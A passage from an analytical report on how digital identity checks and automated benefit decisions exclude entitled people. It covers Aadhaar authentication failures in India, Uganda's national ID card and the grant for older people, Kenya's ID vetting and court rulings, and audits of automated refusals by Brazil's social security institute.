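or about 0.03%. Now suppose that the failures belong to particular people, whose fingers the scanner can never read. Trying again does nothing for them. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, 6.5% of people are shut out, more than 200 times as many as before.

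People who fail tend to make more attempts than people who pass. If those who can never pass try three times before giving up, each adds three failures to the log, so fewer such people can produce the same failure rate. In all three cases below, 6.5% of logged attempts fail.

| Behaviour of 10,000 entitled people | Failed attempts | People never matched |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are random, and everyone tries up to three times | 6.5% | about 3 |
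| The same people always fail, and give up after three tries | 6.5% | about 227 |
| The same people always fail, and give up after one try | 6.5% | 650 |

Authentication failures are probably a mixture of random and persistent ones. A badly placed finger is close to random, and the operator can correct it in seconds, while worn skin persists for months. A lost signal falls in between, since it may block every attempt one afternoon but be restored by the next morning.

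UIDAI counted an authentication as successful even if it took several attempts on the same day, so Pandey's 88% success rate means that 12% still failed after any same-day retries. If everyone who failed had made three independent attempts, each attempt would need a failure rate of about 49% to leave 12% unmatched. With two attempts, the rate would need to be about 35%. Both are far from the rates that the ministry reported for the system as a whole. Either many people gave up after one try, or failures on the same day tended to be correlated. The slide doesn't show whether the same people failed again the following month.

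The failure rate among people who have just failed would do much to separate these cases. It should be about the same as everyone else's if failures are random, and will be close to 100% if the same people keep failing. Comparing attempts within a day and across months would help distinguish a bad connection from an unreadable finger. UIDAI must have been able to group attempts by person in 2018, since it could not otherwise have counted same-day retries as successes.

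Even this would not count the people who went without their benefits, because some of those the scanner rejects get them through a text-message code or a paper list, which UIDAI can't see. UIDAI designed Aadhaar around what it calls "optimal ignorance", so the central database doesn't hold the purpose of each check. This protects privacy, because nobody can use the database to follow a person from the ration shop to the clinic. But it also means that UIDAI has the records of who failed, while the food department has the records of who received grain. To count exclusion, someone has to match the two sets of records, perhaps using a temporary code in place of the Aadhaar number, and then visit a sample of people who failed and have no recorded sale.

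The visits should include people who have stopped trying to authenticate. In its July 2026 report, the parliamentary committee treats about 22 million inactive ration cards as suspect and recommends verifying them, but some may belong to households that gave up after months of rejected fingerprints.

In August 2025 an Indian MP asked whether the government had received complaints about biometric checks, and whether it had surveyed genuine beneficiaries who had lost benefits because of them. The written reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), gives no details of either. It lists the ways people can authenticate and the training that UIDAI provides. In July 2025 parliament's Public Accounts Committee had given UIDAI six weeks to submit a plan to reduce biometric failures, according to Biometric Update's *High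 rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*. In March 2026 another committee recommended that the expansion of direct benefit payments be "aligned with authentication reliability", ThePrint reports. To follow that advice, a ministry would need to know how reliably authentication works for the recipients of each scheme.

### What face recognition fixes and what it requires

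UIDAI launched face authentication in October 2021. A phone app photographs the person and runs a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is facing a living person and not a picture or recording. The central database then compares the photograph with the one from enrolment, using machine-learning software that UIDAI developed.

Annual use of face checks grew from about 170,000 in the financial year 2021–22 to just over a billion in 2024–25. The running total passed two billion on 10 August 2025, according to Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Doubles from 100 Crore to 200 Crore Transactions*. Policy Circle calls face checks marginal, but it seems to have mistaken a daily peak of 15 million in September 2025 for a total. None of these figures measures how often the check succeeds, and a billion transactions could include many failed checks on the elderly people it is supposed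 to help.

The ministry recommends face checks especially for senior citizens and manual labourers. The reasoning is sound, because a face has no ridges to wear away and an ordinary phone can replace a fingerprint scanner. In probabilities, someone with both options is stuck only if both fail:

P(both fail) = P(finger fails) × P(face fails, given that the finger has failed).

For a bricklayer with smooth fingertips, good light and a recent photograph, the second factor, the chance that face recognition also fails, may be small. In a shop with no signal it is 1, because neither check can reach the server. A second biometric therefore protects people against problems with one part of the body, but not against problems that the two checks share. The committee reviewing ration shops asked for reliable offline operation as well as alternative forms of authentication, and the formula supports both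 requests.

Face recognition requires someone to have a smartphone with a working camera, a charged battery and a connection. The Aadhaar holder's face also has to resemble a photograph that may date from 2010, when enrolment began. Holders can update the photograph, but they have to go to an enrolment centre to do it. A woman without a smartphone can still use the service if the dealer or benefits worker has one, but not if she has to run the app at home.

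India's nutrition programme already uses face recognition for the take-home rations it gives to mothers and young children, through an app called Poshan Tracker. A ration card usually covers several people, so a household may be able to send whichever member's fingerprints scan best. Poshan Tracker checks a specific person, so a pregnant woman can't send a relative in her place. If she is ill on distribution day, or the worker's phone fails, the worker needs to be able to hand over the food anyway and record why. Without that option, face recognition would repeat the problem seen with fingerprints in the Jharkhand ration shops.

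UIDAI extended face authentication to ration shops in autumn 2026. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) describes it as an option that states can build into their own systems for places where fingerprint or iris scans cause problems. Adding it to the existing methods should reduce exclusion, since anyone who could pass before still can. But if a state drops fingerprints to save money on scanners, some people who could pass before will start to fail.

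### Blind and low-vision users

Blind people are among those who could lose from a switch to face recognition. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court threatened the national government and UIDAI with contempt proceedings unless they supplied a detailed response and a fixed timetable for letting blind and low-vision people use face authentication on their own. Mohanty (2026) reports in *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* that the advocate Amar Jain had told the court that no workable solution existed despite its earlier orders. The judges noted that people need Aadhaar authentication for pensions, rations and banking, and that those who cannot complete it independently are effectively excluded.

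The camera step is difficult for blind people. A sighted person taking a selfie watches the screen, moves until her face fills the frame and follows the prompts. A blind person typically relies on a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. It can read out a button, but unless the app describes in speech where her face is in the picture, she can't tell that the phone is tilted or that half her face is missing. If she is told to try again without knowing what to change, her attempts are far from independent, and a fourth is not much more likely to succeed than the first.

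Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied this problem in American government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people, 11 of them totally blind. They connect the difficulty to fraud prevention. As AI has made faces and documents easier to fake, agencies have added liveness tests and stricter photo checks to stop impostors. People using screen readers often can't complete these checks alone, so genuine blind applicants may fail them too.

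Many people cope by asking someone for help. The helper may then see their identity numbers, passwords and financial details, so a check intended to prevent impersonation can give the helper the means to impersonate them. Jain raised the same privacy concern in India. Oommen and Sharma's sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and American websites differ from an Indian app, but the same problems can arise with any check designed for people who can see the screen.

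Fingerprints may suit this group better. Oommen and Sharma cite an earlier survey of 325 blind and low-vision people in twelve countries, who rated fingerprints the most accessible and trusted way to authenticate on a mobile phone. People can learn by touch where the sensor is on their own phone, which may not be true of a scanner on a shop counter. A labourer with worn fingertips needs the face check and a blind pensioner may need the fingerprint, so one method can't serve both. Oommen and Sharma recommend offering several ways to verify identity, including some that require neither sight nor biometrics.

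Governments can withdraw a way of proving identity, as the United States did in early 2025. Its Social Security Administration stopped verifying identity by phone for many services, so people had to use a website with photo checks or go in person, just as field offices were closing. After protests, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the in-person visit.

UIDAI's redesigned website and app, announced alongside the ration-shop extension, have adjustable text, keyboard navigation and screen-reader support, which should help blind users reach the face check. The court's warning, about six weeks later, concerned whether they could complete it.

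### The government's case and the 2026 rules

The government defends the checks as a way to remove duplicate and ineligible claims and get benefits to the right people faster, without paperwork. The parliamentary committee on rations reports that states removed 68 million cards between 2013 and 2025 and credits the removals with improving targeting. Some of those cards were certainly false, but interviewers in Jharkhand found that most of the cancelled cards in their sample belonged to real households, so the total can't be treated as a count of fraud.

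Ministers also point to the law. According to the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI enabling multi modal authentication facilitating periodic updation and strengthening infrastructure* (2026), a government press release, the Aadhaar Act forbids officials to deny an eligible person benefits because authentication has failed or because she has no Aadhaar number, and requires them to accept another viable form of identification. On this account, a failed scan delays an entitled person by a few minutes. This would be a strong answer if officials followed the law consistently, but the government has offered less evidence for it than for any other part of its case. Counting how often each scheme used an alternative, and measuring how long people waited, would provide some.

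From 1 October 2026, households must have completed a biometric Aadhaar check to buy subsidised cooking gas cylinders. By 19 September, 274 million consumers, or 89.9% of the total, had done so, according to the Free Press Journal's *LPG Subsidy Rule Changes From October 1*. The remaining 31 million or so can still buy gas, but at the market price. The subsidy on a standard cylinder was about 210 rupees in September and 721 in June, so the cost of being unverified depends heavily on the month.

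The government's stated aims are to stop businesses from using household cylinders and to remove duplicate connections. The check suits the second aim better, because a fingerprint can't show whether a cylinder ends up in a restaurant kitchen.

The gas rule is gentler than the ration-shop check in one respect, because customers who pass don't need to repeat it. Verification had also been open since October 2023, with several deadline extensions, and people could complete it at home when a cylinder arrived, at a distributor's showroom or in an app. Random failures should have almost disappeared by then. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of failing, six attempts per person would leave about 23 out of 305 million people unverified. The 31 million must therefore be mostly people who had not tried, were not eligible or faced an obstacle that repeated attempts don't remove. The ministry's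 completion figure does not distinguish between these groups.

People who stay unverified also have to register their "choice" to pay the market price through a website, app, WhatsApp chatbot or automated phone line. A customer whose fingerprints never scan would then appear in the records as having declined the subsidy. In *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, Burt (2026) questions how voluntary Aadhaar remains under such a rule. Aadhaar is still optional in a sense for households that can afford the market price, but the subsidy exists largely for those that can't.

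Two weeks after the gas rule took effect, the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued a notification that, by contrast, allows alternatives to Aadhaar. Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) reports that officials must check other documents at once when a biometric match fails, and may not refuse anyone solely because of a machine's error. People without Aadhaar can enrol with papers such as a voter card, driving licence or bank passbook. The notification also provides for staff training and prompt investigation of complaints. Another Hindi newspaper, Amar Ujala (2026), also describes arrangements for failed biometrics and alternative documents.

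Patrika presents the notification as relief for people who lose rations and pensions, but the social justice ministry's rules may cover only its own schemes, and a different ministry runs the ration system. The Aadhaar Act already required alternatives, but the notification could add an instruction specific enough for a clerk to act on. A ration dealer also needs a way to record grain he gives to people who show a voter card, because his next delivery may depend on his electronic sales.

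## National ID as a condition of service in Uganda and Kenya

Indian law requires officials to accept another document when an Aadhaar check fails, though they do not always do so. Uganda required one document, the national identity card, for public health care and for a cash grant to the very old. A 2021 study estimated that between 23% and 33% of adults did not have the card. Uganda has since printed 15.4 million new cards in a renewal drive, but in September 2026 about 5.4 million were still uncollected, and banks were turning away some people who had collected theirs. In Kenya, some citizens have struggled to get an ID. The High Court stopped the rollout of a new ID there in 2021 because the government had not first assessed the risks.

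### Counting adults without a card

*Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira et al., 2021) reports on a seven-month study of Uganda's national ID card, Ndaga Muntu, that began in November 2020. Researchers from New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan organisations, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights and Unwanted Witness, spoke to 263 women and older people, 162 health workers and administrators, and 34 local officials in six districts. The women and older people had already had problems with the card, so their accounts show how people lose services but not how often this happens.

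To estimate the scale, the researchers divided official counts of issued cards by projections of the adult population:

- 12.7 million cards ÷ 18.9 million adults = 67% in 2019, using the Auditor General's count, which leaves 33% without a card
- 15.23 million cards ÷ 19.7 million adults = 77% in March 2020, using the interior minister's count, which leaves 23%

The range exists mostly because government offices disagree. The National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA), which issues the cards, reported 14.6 million of them in October 2018, almost 2 million more than the auditor counted the following year. Cioffi and colleagues say they cannot guarantee any of these figures.

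According to the minister's figures, NIRA had printed 18.32 million cards, but about 3.1 million of them had not reached anyone, and about 4.5 million adults had no card. If each undelivered card belonged to a different living adult, roughly seven in ten adults without a card had one already printed. Over the next fourteen months, NIRA issued fewer than 40,000 more cards, while the adult population was growing by about 800,000 a year.

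### Clinics and the grant for older people

Public health centres began asking for the national ID card in 2019. Before that, patients had not needed any particular document. In February 2021 the researchers were at a health centre in Kayunga when a pregnant woman they call Rebecca arrived, bleeding. Staff told her they would not treat her unless she showed her card.

Asking for the card did little to confirm anyone's identity. Rural health workers copied the number into a paper booklet, which usually stayed in a locked room, and few had a scanner or card reader. Some workers saw a purpose in the rule. One nurse said that many Congolese people came to her facility and that the authorities wanted to keep the medicine for Ugandans.

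At Bukana Health Centre III, in Uganda's Namayingo district, staff refused to treat a sick child whose mother had no national ID card. The child went into convulsions, an angry crowd gathered, and the staff relented. Afterwards they stopped strictly requiring the card. The staff had to devise this override themselves, and it helped only people who used that health centre. The government also planned to require the card for Covid-19 vaccination, but CHRGJ (2021) reports that it quickly dropped the plan after ISER and Unwanted Witness sued.

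For older people, the problem is often a wrong date of birth on the card. Uganda's Senior Citizens' Grant, part of a programme called SAGE, pays 25,000 shillings (about $7) a month to people aged 80 and over. Few Ugandans have a birth certificate, and many older people could not remember their exact date of birth when they registered. Okye, a blind man of 88, is 79 according to his card, which makes him too young for the grant. He can't travel to the district office to correct the date, and he can't pay the fee.

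In 2021, early results from checks by local officials suggested that at least 50,000 older Ugandans had errors on their cards or had been unable to register. If all of them were really over 80, they made up about a quarter of the roughly 197,700 people in that age group. In allAfrica's *43,000 Elderly Ugandans Locked Out of Sage Benefits Over National ID Errors* (2026), the head of SAGE, Steven Kasaija, says he has received 43,000 complaints from eligible people whose cards show the wrong age. About 318,000 people receive the grant. He described mothers recorded as 70 who have sons of 80. The programme goes by the card even when anyone who knows the family can see that the date is wrong.

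ISER's *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026) puts the cost of correcting some errors at up to 200,000 shillings, or eight months of the grant. If the correction needs legal steps such as a deed poll, the total can approach a million shillings, or nearly forty months of the grant. According to an opinion piece in The Observer, applicants may also need a sworn declaration and a police report.

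During the grant's pilot, community members helped identify who was old enough, and applicants could prove their age in several ways. Under the card system, local council chairpersons lost the authority to vouch for people they had known all their lives. Younger Ugandans will also have difficulty proving their age, since recent estimates in the 2021 study suggested that only 13% of children under one had their births registered. NIRA's outgoing director admitted that the agency had started by registering people for elections and should have started with births.

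### Four states of ID coverage

Coverage figures for a national ID usually count people registered or cards issued. But to use a service that requires the card, a person has to be registered, hold the card, have correct details on it, and find a service counter that can use it. If 1,000 people are entitled to a grant, some may drop out at each step.

| State | Share of people in the previous state | People remaining |
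|---|---|---|
| Registered | 92% | 920 |
| Holding the card | 85% | 782 |
| Card correct | 90% | 704 |
| Card usable at the counter | 95% | 669 |

The government could truthfully announce 92% coverage while a third of the entitled people received nothing.

Based on the table, another registration drive could help at most the 80 people who are unregistered. The 138 people in the largest group only need someone to give them a card that exists or could be printed. Another 78 need a correction, and 35 need the office they are visiting to fix its equipment or software.

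Whether a card is correct and usable also depends on the service. Okye's wrong birth date keeps him from getting the grant, but it would not matter to a clinic that copies his number into a booklet. A card that won't scan may be useless at a bank but work fine at the same clinic.

### The renewal drive

In May 2025 NIRA began a mass drive to register more people and replace old cards, using around 10,000 temporary workers. ISER reports 14.3 million renewals and updates, but only 6.4 million new registrations out of a planned 17.2 million. The Observer's *NIRA stuck with 5.4 million uncollected national IDs* (2026) reports that NIRA had printed about 15.4 million new cards and issued about 10 million by September 2026.

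Most of the temporary workers had left by then, and NIRA had 201 permanent staff serving the public, or one for about every 27,000 uncollected cards. Its director, Rosemary Kisembo, told MPs that handing out the cards would take about nine months even if temporary staff did nothing else. One MP replied that staff numbers couldn't be the whole explanation, because even picking up a card was difficult. Some of the people waiting may still have an old card that works. Another 10.9 million Ugandans were not on the register, but that figure probably includes many children, so it can't be compared with the 2021 estimate for adults.

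People who collected a new card could still be refused service. allAfrica's *MPs Demand Answers From NIRA Over Dysfunctional Qr Codes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an MP complained that banks were rejecting the cards because the QR codes would not scan. NIRA had acknowledged the fault in February and promised to fix it by the end of March. Meanwhile, some cardholders had to pay 5,000 shillings for a letter from NIRA confirming their identity.

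Another MP, Paul Mwiru, told Parliament that his bank had frozen his account and refused his new card, according to Uganda Online's *Government Moves to Synchronise New National IDs Following Verification Complaints* (2026). A minister promised that NIRA would activate the new cards. On 18 November, The Independent's *NINS* (2026) reported that NIRA had declared its system for letting authorised institutions check the register "fully operational". This should help at banks that have connected to the system, but a count of accepted and rejected cards would be better evidence of that than NIRA's announcement.

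### The court case

In February 2022 Uganda's government said that 54,559 older people would miss the Senior Citizens Grant because they had no national ID, according to Nile Post's *Gov't dragged to court over mandatory use of national IDs by elderly* (2022). That April, ISER, Unwanted Witness and a third organisation sued the government and NIRA, the national ID authority, asking the High Court to make the government accept other forms of identification for health care and the grant. CHRGJ's *Everyone Counts Initiative* lists an expert affidavit by Reetika Khera, an economist who has documented exclusion under Aadhaar, India's ID system.

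The government denied that the requirement excluded anyone. In Daily Monitor's *AG asks court to dismiss petition against use of national IDs*, the government's witness argues that the system is inclusive because it "allows all persons regardless of age to access registration services". But being allowed to register only helps people reach the first of the four states. Okye had registered, and the resulting record kept him from the grant.

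The court ruled in 2025. The Observer's opinion piece reports that Justice Boniface Wamala acknowledged that "misfeasance" (doing a lawful task improperly) by the agencies had excluded eligible people, but ordered no reforms. *The Ghost in the Machine*, a case study by GlobalSouth.AI, dates the ruling it describes to 10 June and says the court also held that Ndaga Muntu was not a "digital ID system" because it works mainly offline. Clinics did work mostly on paper, but a missing card or a wrong date excludes people even when the clinic doesn't use a computer.

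### Uganda's reasons and the estimated savings

Uganda's government first presented the card as a security measure. General Aronda Nyakairima, who took charge of the project in 2013, called it an addition to "our arsenal of security weapons" and later told Parliament that it would help against terrorism, crime and "ghost" workers on the public payroll. Ministers now emphasise its administrative uses. In allAfrica's *National ID At Heart of Uganda's Future, Kamuntu Says* (2026), the interior minister argues that the country can't plan without accurate population data. The finance ministry wants to replace tax numbers with ID numbers to remove duplicates and bring more people into the tax system.

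Cioffi and colleagues found only one published cost-benefit analysis, by the ResilientAfrica Network at Makerere University. It compared costs of $56.2 million, mostly from 2014, with estimated benefits to the government of $42.6 million a year. Cioffi and colleagues put the cost at $206 million or more over ten years. If the estimated benefits are real, they would still repay that in about five years.

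Most of the expected savings came from less duplication in voter registration and fewer ghost workers. Neither requires clinics to ask patients who need urgent care for an ID card. The estimated saving on SAGE was $288,000, enough to pay the grant to about 3,500 people for a year. If 50,000 eligible people lost the grant because of the card, they would lose about $4 million a year in total, around fourteen times the estimated saving. The Makerere study left out such losses because it counted costs and benefits only for the government.

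### Why some Kenyans could not get an ID

In Kenya, adults need a national ID for much of daily life, and many government services are now online. Most applicants prove their citizenship with a birth certificate and a parent's ID. For decades, Kenyan Somalis, Nubians and some other communities also had to go before a vetting committee, which could include elders, local administrators and security officers. The committee might question them about their family or ask for a grandparent's papers.

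Officials defended vetting as a way to stop foreigners from obtaining Kenyan IDs. Somalis live on both sides of the border with Somalia, so officials treated Somali ethnicity as a reason to doubt an applicant's nationality. Nubians faced similar doubts because they descend from Sudanese soldiers whom the British brought to Kenya more than a century ago. An applicant whose grandparents never had papers could fail vetting even if she and her parents were born in Kenya. In February 2025, President William Ruto signed a proclamation ending the extra vetting in border counties.

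During droughts, some Kenyan Somali families living near the Dadaab refugee camps registered as refugees to get food and other help, and the register stored their fingerprints. When the children applied for national IDs years later, their fingerprints matched the register and officials refused them as foreigners. The matches were correct, but officials wrongly assumed that everyone in the register came from another country. A more accurate fingerprint system would only have led them to refuse more of these citizens.

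### The Huduma Namba ruling and Maisha Namba

In 2019 Kenya collected the personal details of tens of millions of people for a new identity number, Huduma Namba. The law behind it provided for one document to replace several and a register for verifying identity. It also made officials responsible for correcting errors, on request or on their own initiative, according to a January 2020 High Court judgment published by Kenya Law. That duty is of little use to people who could not register, because they have no entry to correct. The judges let the scheme continue on the condition that the government put adequate legal safeguards in place.

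Kenya's government began rolling out cards in November 2020. In October 2021, Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the decision to roll them out because nobody had carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the country's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires before any high-risk use of personal data. The government argued that the Act couldn't apply because it had collected the data before the Act came into force. The judge disagreed and ordered an assessment before the rollout went any further.

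Section 31 of the Act requires an organisation to describe how and why it will process the data, and to assess whether this is necessary and proportionate. It must also assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and explain the safeguards it will use. An agency that assessed the risks thoroughly could have asked who lacks a birth certificate, or whom the refugee register wrongly lists as foreign. But an agency could also write at length about encryption and access to the database without counting anyone who would be refused a card. The ruling usefully required the government to look for risks before launch, but it did not guarantee that anyone would consider the risk of exclusion.

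The next government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, a number meant to last for life. Diarra (2026), in *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*, reports that a court-ordered halt to the rollout in 2023–24 ended in August 2024, and that the rollout is continuing despite objections over data protection. The 1.7 million figure is the number of cards, so it does not include applicants whom officials turned away.

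## Automated benefit decisions in Brazil

Brazil's National Social Security Institute, INSS, serves about 37 million people and decides many new claims without a staff member reading them. In the first half of 2025, its software closed 543,419 claims for six kinds of benefit and refused 280,231 of them, or 52%, according to *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), a report by INSS's own auditors. The auditors examined 261 of the refusals and found that 110 were based on answers that conflicted with the claimant's documents or with official records. Many of these claimants had managed to apply but had misread a question or had worked for years without leaving an official record, whereas people in Uganda and Kenya often lost services because they had no card to show.

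### From the app to a decision

People claim benefits by phone or through an app and website called Meu INSS ("My INSS"). INSS had a long backlog, so in 2017 it began automating decisions, starting with old-age pensions for urban workers. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) reports that more than 700,000 new applications arrive each month. INSS says it can now grant a survivor's pension in 12 hours.

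The claimant fills in a form and attaches documents. Software then looks the person up in government databases, including the National Register of Social Information (CNIS), which records jobs, wages and social security contributions. It tags the claim with coded features that INSS calls "divergences", such as "the retirement calculator finds no entitlement". The claimant's answers, the tags and the presence of certain attachments together determine the claim's "scenario". Each scenario has a scripted action, which can be to pass the claim to the benefit system for a decision, ask for more documents or refuse the claim.

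CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the federal comptroller general, explains that the software checks whether the claimant has attached a file in the right slot, but not what the file contains. A blank page in the slot for proof of marriage would count the same as a marriage certificate. A certificate filed under "other documents", or added after the claim went in, would not count.

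INSS uses machine learning to create the scenarios. A tool called Decision Support searches pending claims, groups similar ones and identifies groups that a script could handle. The script then issues any refusal without scoring how likely the person is to be entitled to the benefit.

For retirement claims, the script counts every period of work in CNIS as valid, including doubtful ones, and adds any that the claimant has typed in. It refuses a claim only if the total still falls short. This is a sensible way to avoid wrongful refusals, but it depends on claimants noticing which jobs are missing from CNIS and adding them correctly.

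Nicolás and Sampaio cite a 2021 audit that found 24.3 million personal entries in the register with incomplete, invalid or inconsistent information. Some people have two entries because they registered twice. Others have an old job with no end date, so they still appear to be employed. In 2022 the software refused 120,220 claims for disability assistance because the claimant seemed to have a current job or had declared some paid work in the welfare register. On 30 December that year the government stopped refusing claims on the basis of such a declaration alone. The following month there were only 112 refusals for either reason, 28 of them automatic, so most of the earlier refusals had probably depended on the declaration. CGU notes that people refused before the change had to reapply, appeal or go to court.

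Audits of claims also leave out people who never file one. Nicolás and Sampaio cite a survey in which 86% of Brazilians, but only 77% of those earning up to one minimum wage, had used the internet in 2022. Among people over 60, 19% had used an online government service for employment or social security in the previous year.

### 623 scenarios without a description

INSS's rules state that automatic decisions use the same criteria as staff decisions and produce the same results. To check this, the auditors asked for a description of the scenarios, but the technology department replied that it had no consolidated report on them. A database search in October 2025 found 623 scenarios for the six benefits, of which 536 were active. The entries gave only a code and a name, so they did not show which combination of answers led to a refusal or which scenarios the machine-learning tool had found.

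In terms of Jackson's formula, the specification existed as running software but not as a document. Programmers could presumably reconstruct each scenario from the system's settings, but until someone did, nobody could go through the scenarios and check what each one assumed about the claimant.

Nicolás and Sampaio asked for details of the system under Brazil's access-to-information law, and INSS refused on security grounds. This reason has some merit, since fraudsters could use a list of answers that lead to automatic payment. But INSS also had no such list for its own auditors, which security concerns don't explain.

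INSS's rules on automation did not mention the pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome, but the software closed 563 claims for it in six months, granting 22 and refusing 541. To receive the pension, a child must already get a disability assistance payment, and the family must agree to give that payment up. The form asked, "Optou pelo B60?" ("Did you opt for B60?"), without explaining that B60 is INSS's internal code for the pension the family was applying for. In 24 of the 36 claims that the auditors read, the answer was no. Some of these children may not have qualified anyway, but it is unlikely that two-thirds of the families applied for a pension they did not want.

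None of the 36 files contained an extract from CNIS or the benefit system. Each contained the family's answers and a note that INSS had refused the claim, with no reason given.

INSS had one performance indicator for automation, the share of claims that the software closed, with a target of 55% by the end of 2025. Refusals counted towards it as much as grants, including repeat refusals of the same family. In the sample of 261 refusals, 78 people had made at least one new application, 24 of them had made two or more, and one person had applied ten times in six months.

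### A survivor's pension for an 11-year-old

On 5 March 2025 someone applied for a survivor's pension on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent, a rural worker, had died. The applicant stated that they were acting as a representative. They then chose "child over 21" in answer to "What is your relationship to the deceased person?" and answered no when asked whether "you" had a disability. An adult child without a disability is not normally entitled to the pension, so the software refused the claim.

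The answers fit an older sibling applying for a younger one and were probably true. The claim also contained documents and personal details showing that the dependant was 11, but the script did not use them.

The system was supposed to pay dependent children, but its specification in effect refused anyone who answered "child over 21" and "no disability". That rule works only if the answers describe the person who will receive the money. An 11-year-old usually can't make a claim alone, so someone else has to fill in the form, and an honest helper who takes "you" literally will describe themselves instead of the child. INSS's auditors observe that such claims would go through properly only if the applicant gave untrue answers.

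The form asked whether a representative was applying, but the later questions were the same whatever the answer. Parents claiming the benefit for prisoners' families had the same trouble. One parent, asked about "your" relationship to the prisoner, answered "separated or divorced", although the claim was for the prisoner's young child.

Unfamiliar words caused other refusals. The form asked whether the dependant was "emancipated", a legal status that gives some teenagers the rights of adults. Applicants said yes for children aged 12, 9 and 1. The software already had the children's ages, and the auditors recommended using them to reject impossible answers.

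Some refusal letters told unmarried partners that their documents did not prove the relationship, although the software does not read documents and no staff member had seen them. In several cases, the partner had attached the proof but answered on the form that there was none. A widow who believed the letter might spend weeks looking for better evidence when she only needed to change one answer on the form.

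The auditors judged that inconsistent answers were the deciding factor in 46 of the 60 refusals of survivor's pensions in their sample and 35 of the 56 refusals to prisoners' families, but in only two of the 50 or so maternity claims. The sample took roughly similar numbers from most of the benefits, whatever their share of the caseload, so its overall rate of 42% can't be applied to all 280,231 refusals. The report's counts also don't quite match, because it finds contradictory answers in 37 of the survivor's pension claims but attributes 46 refusals to them.

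Some of the 110 refusals may have been correct. One of the two maternity claimants was not insured, so INSS would have refused her in any case. Fifteen of the 261 people (6%) later obtained their benefit by applying again, and staff decided each of those applications. The true share of entitled people is probably higher, because 183 people had not reapplied and some of them may have given up.

The two maternity refusals came from a question INSS had known about for years, which asked whether the applicant had stopped work. In August 2022, INSS began automatically refusing maternity pay to anyone who answered no. The benefit requires only a temporary break, but CGU pointed out that a woman with a job to return to could easily think the question meant leaving for good. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, of which 51,883 were automatic. Staff had rarely refused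 anyone for this reason, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a new mother is still working.

By 2025 the question was worded more simply, but answering "no" still led directly to refusal. The CNIS register showed that both women in the later sample had stopped work. The clearer wording probably helped some applicants, but checking answers against the register before refusing claims would have caught both errors.

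### Rural workers' unconfirmed years

Brazil gives pensions to people who have farmed or fished in small family operations, even if they never had an employer to record their wages. INSS calls them "special insured" workers. They declare when they worked, and the software checks their declarations against government databases such as the register for a family-farming programme.

When the databases neither confirm nor contradict a period, INSS marks it as pending. Its rules require staff to review pending periods, so the software should pass these claims to a person, who can ask the claimant for documents and must allow at least 30 days to send them. The auditors list nine claims with pending periods that the software instead refused without asking for documents. The department that manages insured workers' records agreed that the automation appeared to break the rules.

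Two of the nine claimants would have qualified if documents had confirmed their pending years. A rural old-age pension generally requires 15 years of work. One claimant had declared work from January 2005 onwards. The databases confirmed the period from January 2010 to May 2021, a little over 11 years, and left the first five years pending. With those five years, the total came to 16 years and 5 months. The second claimant had about eight and a half confirmed years and more than 19 pending.

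When the reference register confirms a year of work, INSS can accept that year without asking for documents. When the register has no entry, the worker may have been doing something else, or may have farmed without ever joining the programme. INSS's written rules therefore treated a missing entry as unresolved, but the automated system treated it as a reason to refuse.

The matching could also be too loose. When one woman claimed maternity pay as a farmer, the software used the national register of fishers to confirm some of her years of work, though she had not said that she fished. It had looked for any confirming record from the right period, without checking whether the record was for the same work.

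The auditors do not estimate how many rural claims contain this fault, and nine examples are too few to support an estimate. They gave INSS 180 days, until about July 2026, to carry out all their recommendations, including routing pending rural claims to staff and documenting every scenario.

### Automatic and manual refusals compared

The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the federal government, found many mistakes in refusals made by staff as well as in automatic ones. Correio da Manhã (2025) reports that 10.94% of automatic refusals broke INSS's standards, compared with 13.20% of manual ones. Aroldo Cedraz, the judge in charge of the case, considered both rates too high.

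Staff told the court's auditors that INSS valued speed far more than quality. According to Folhapress, a Brazilian news agency, staff had productivity targets tied to pay and often took technical questions to a WhatsApp group because they got answers there sooner. A rushed official can refuse an 11-year-old's claim just as an automated system can, so letting officials override the system helps only if they have time to read the file.

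But the comparison does not show that the software makes better decisions than staff. The automatic refusals date from January to May 2024 and the manual ones from 2023. More importantly, as the court noted, automation handles the simpler claims, leaving the difficult ones to staff.

With invented figures, the software can have the lower overall error rate even if it is worse at every kind of claim:

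| Who refused | Errors in simple claims | Errors in difficult claims | Share of refusals that were simple | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 40% | 97% | 10.9% |
| Staff | 2% | 15% | 14% | 13.2% |

The real figures may be very different. To measure them, INSS could take a random sample of claims that the software is about to refuse, have staff decide them without seeing its result, and ask a separate group to review both decisions.

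The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Folhapress reports that another 28.64% of the automatic cases contained inconsistencies that could have led to a wrongful refusal. Adding these to the 10.94% gives nearly 40%, close to the 42% in INSS's later internal audit, though the samples differ. The 10.94% seems to count refusals that the court judged faulty, while the higher figure also includes those based on doubtful information. Folhapress gives no comparable figure for cases decided by staff.

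INSS replied that its own quality checks had upheld about 92% of the nearly 30,000 decisions reviewed in a year. That figure appears to cover grants as well as refusals, and it includes decisions that needed correction but kept the same outcome, so it can be accurate even if more than one refusal in ten is faulty. The court's audit left out sickness, disability and social assistance benefits, so none of its percentages cover the refusals that resulted from open job records.

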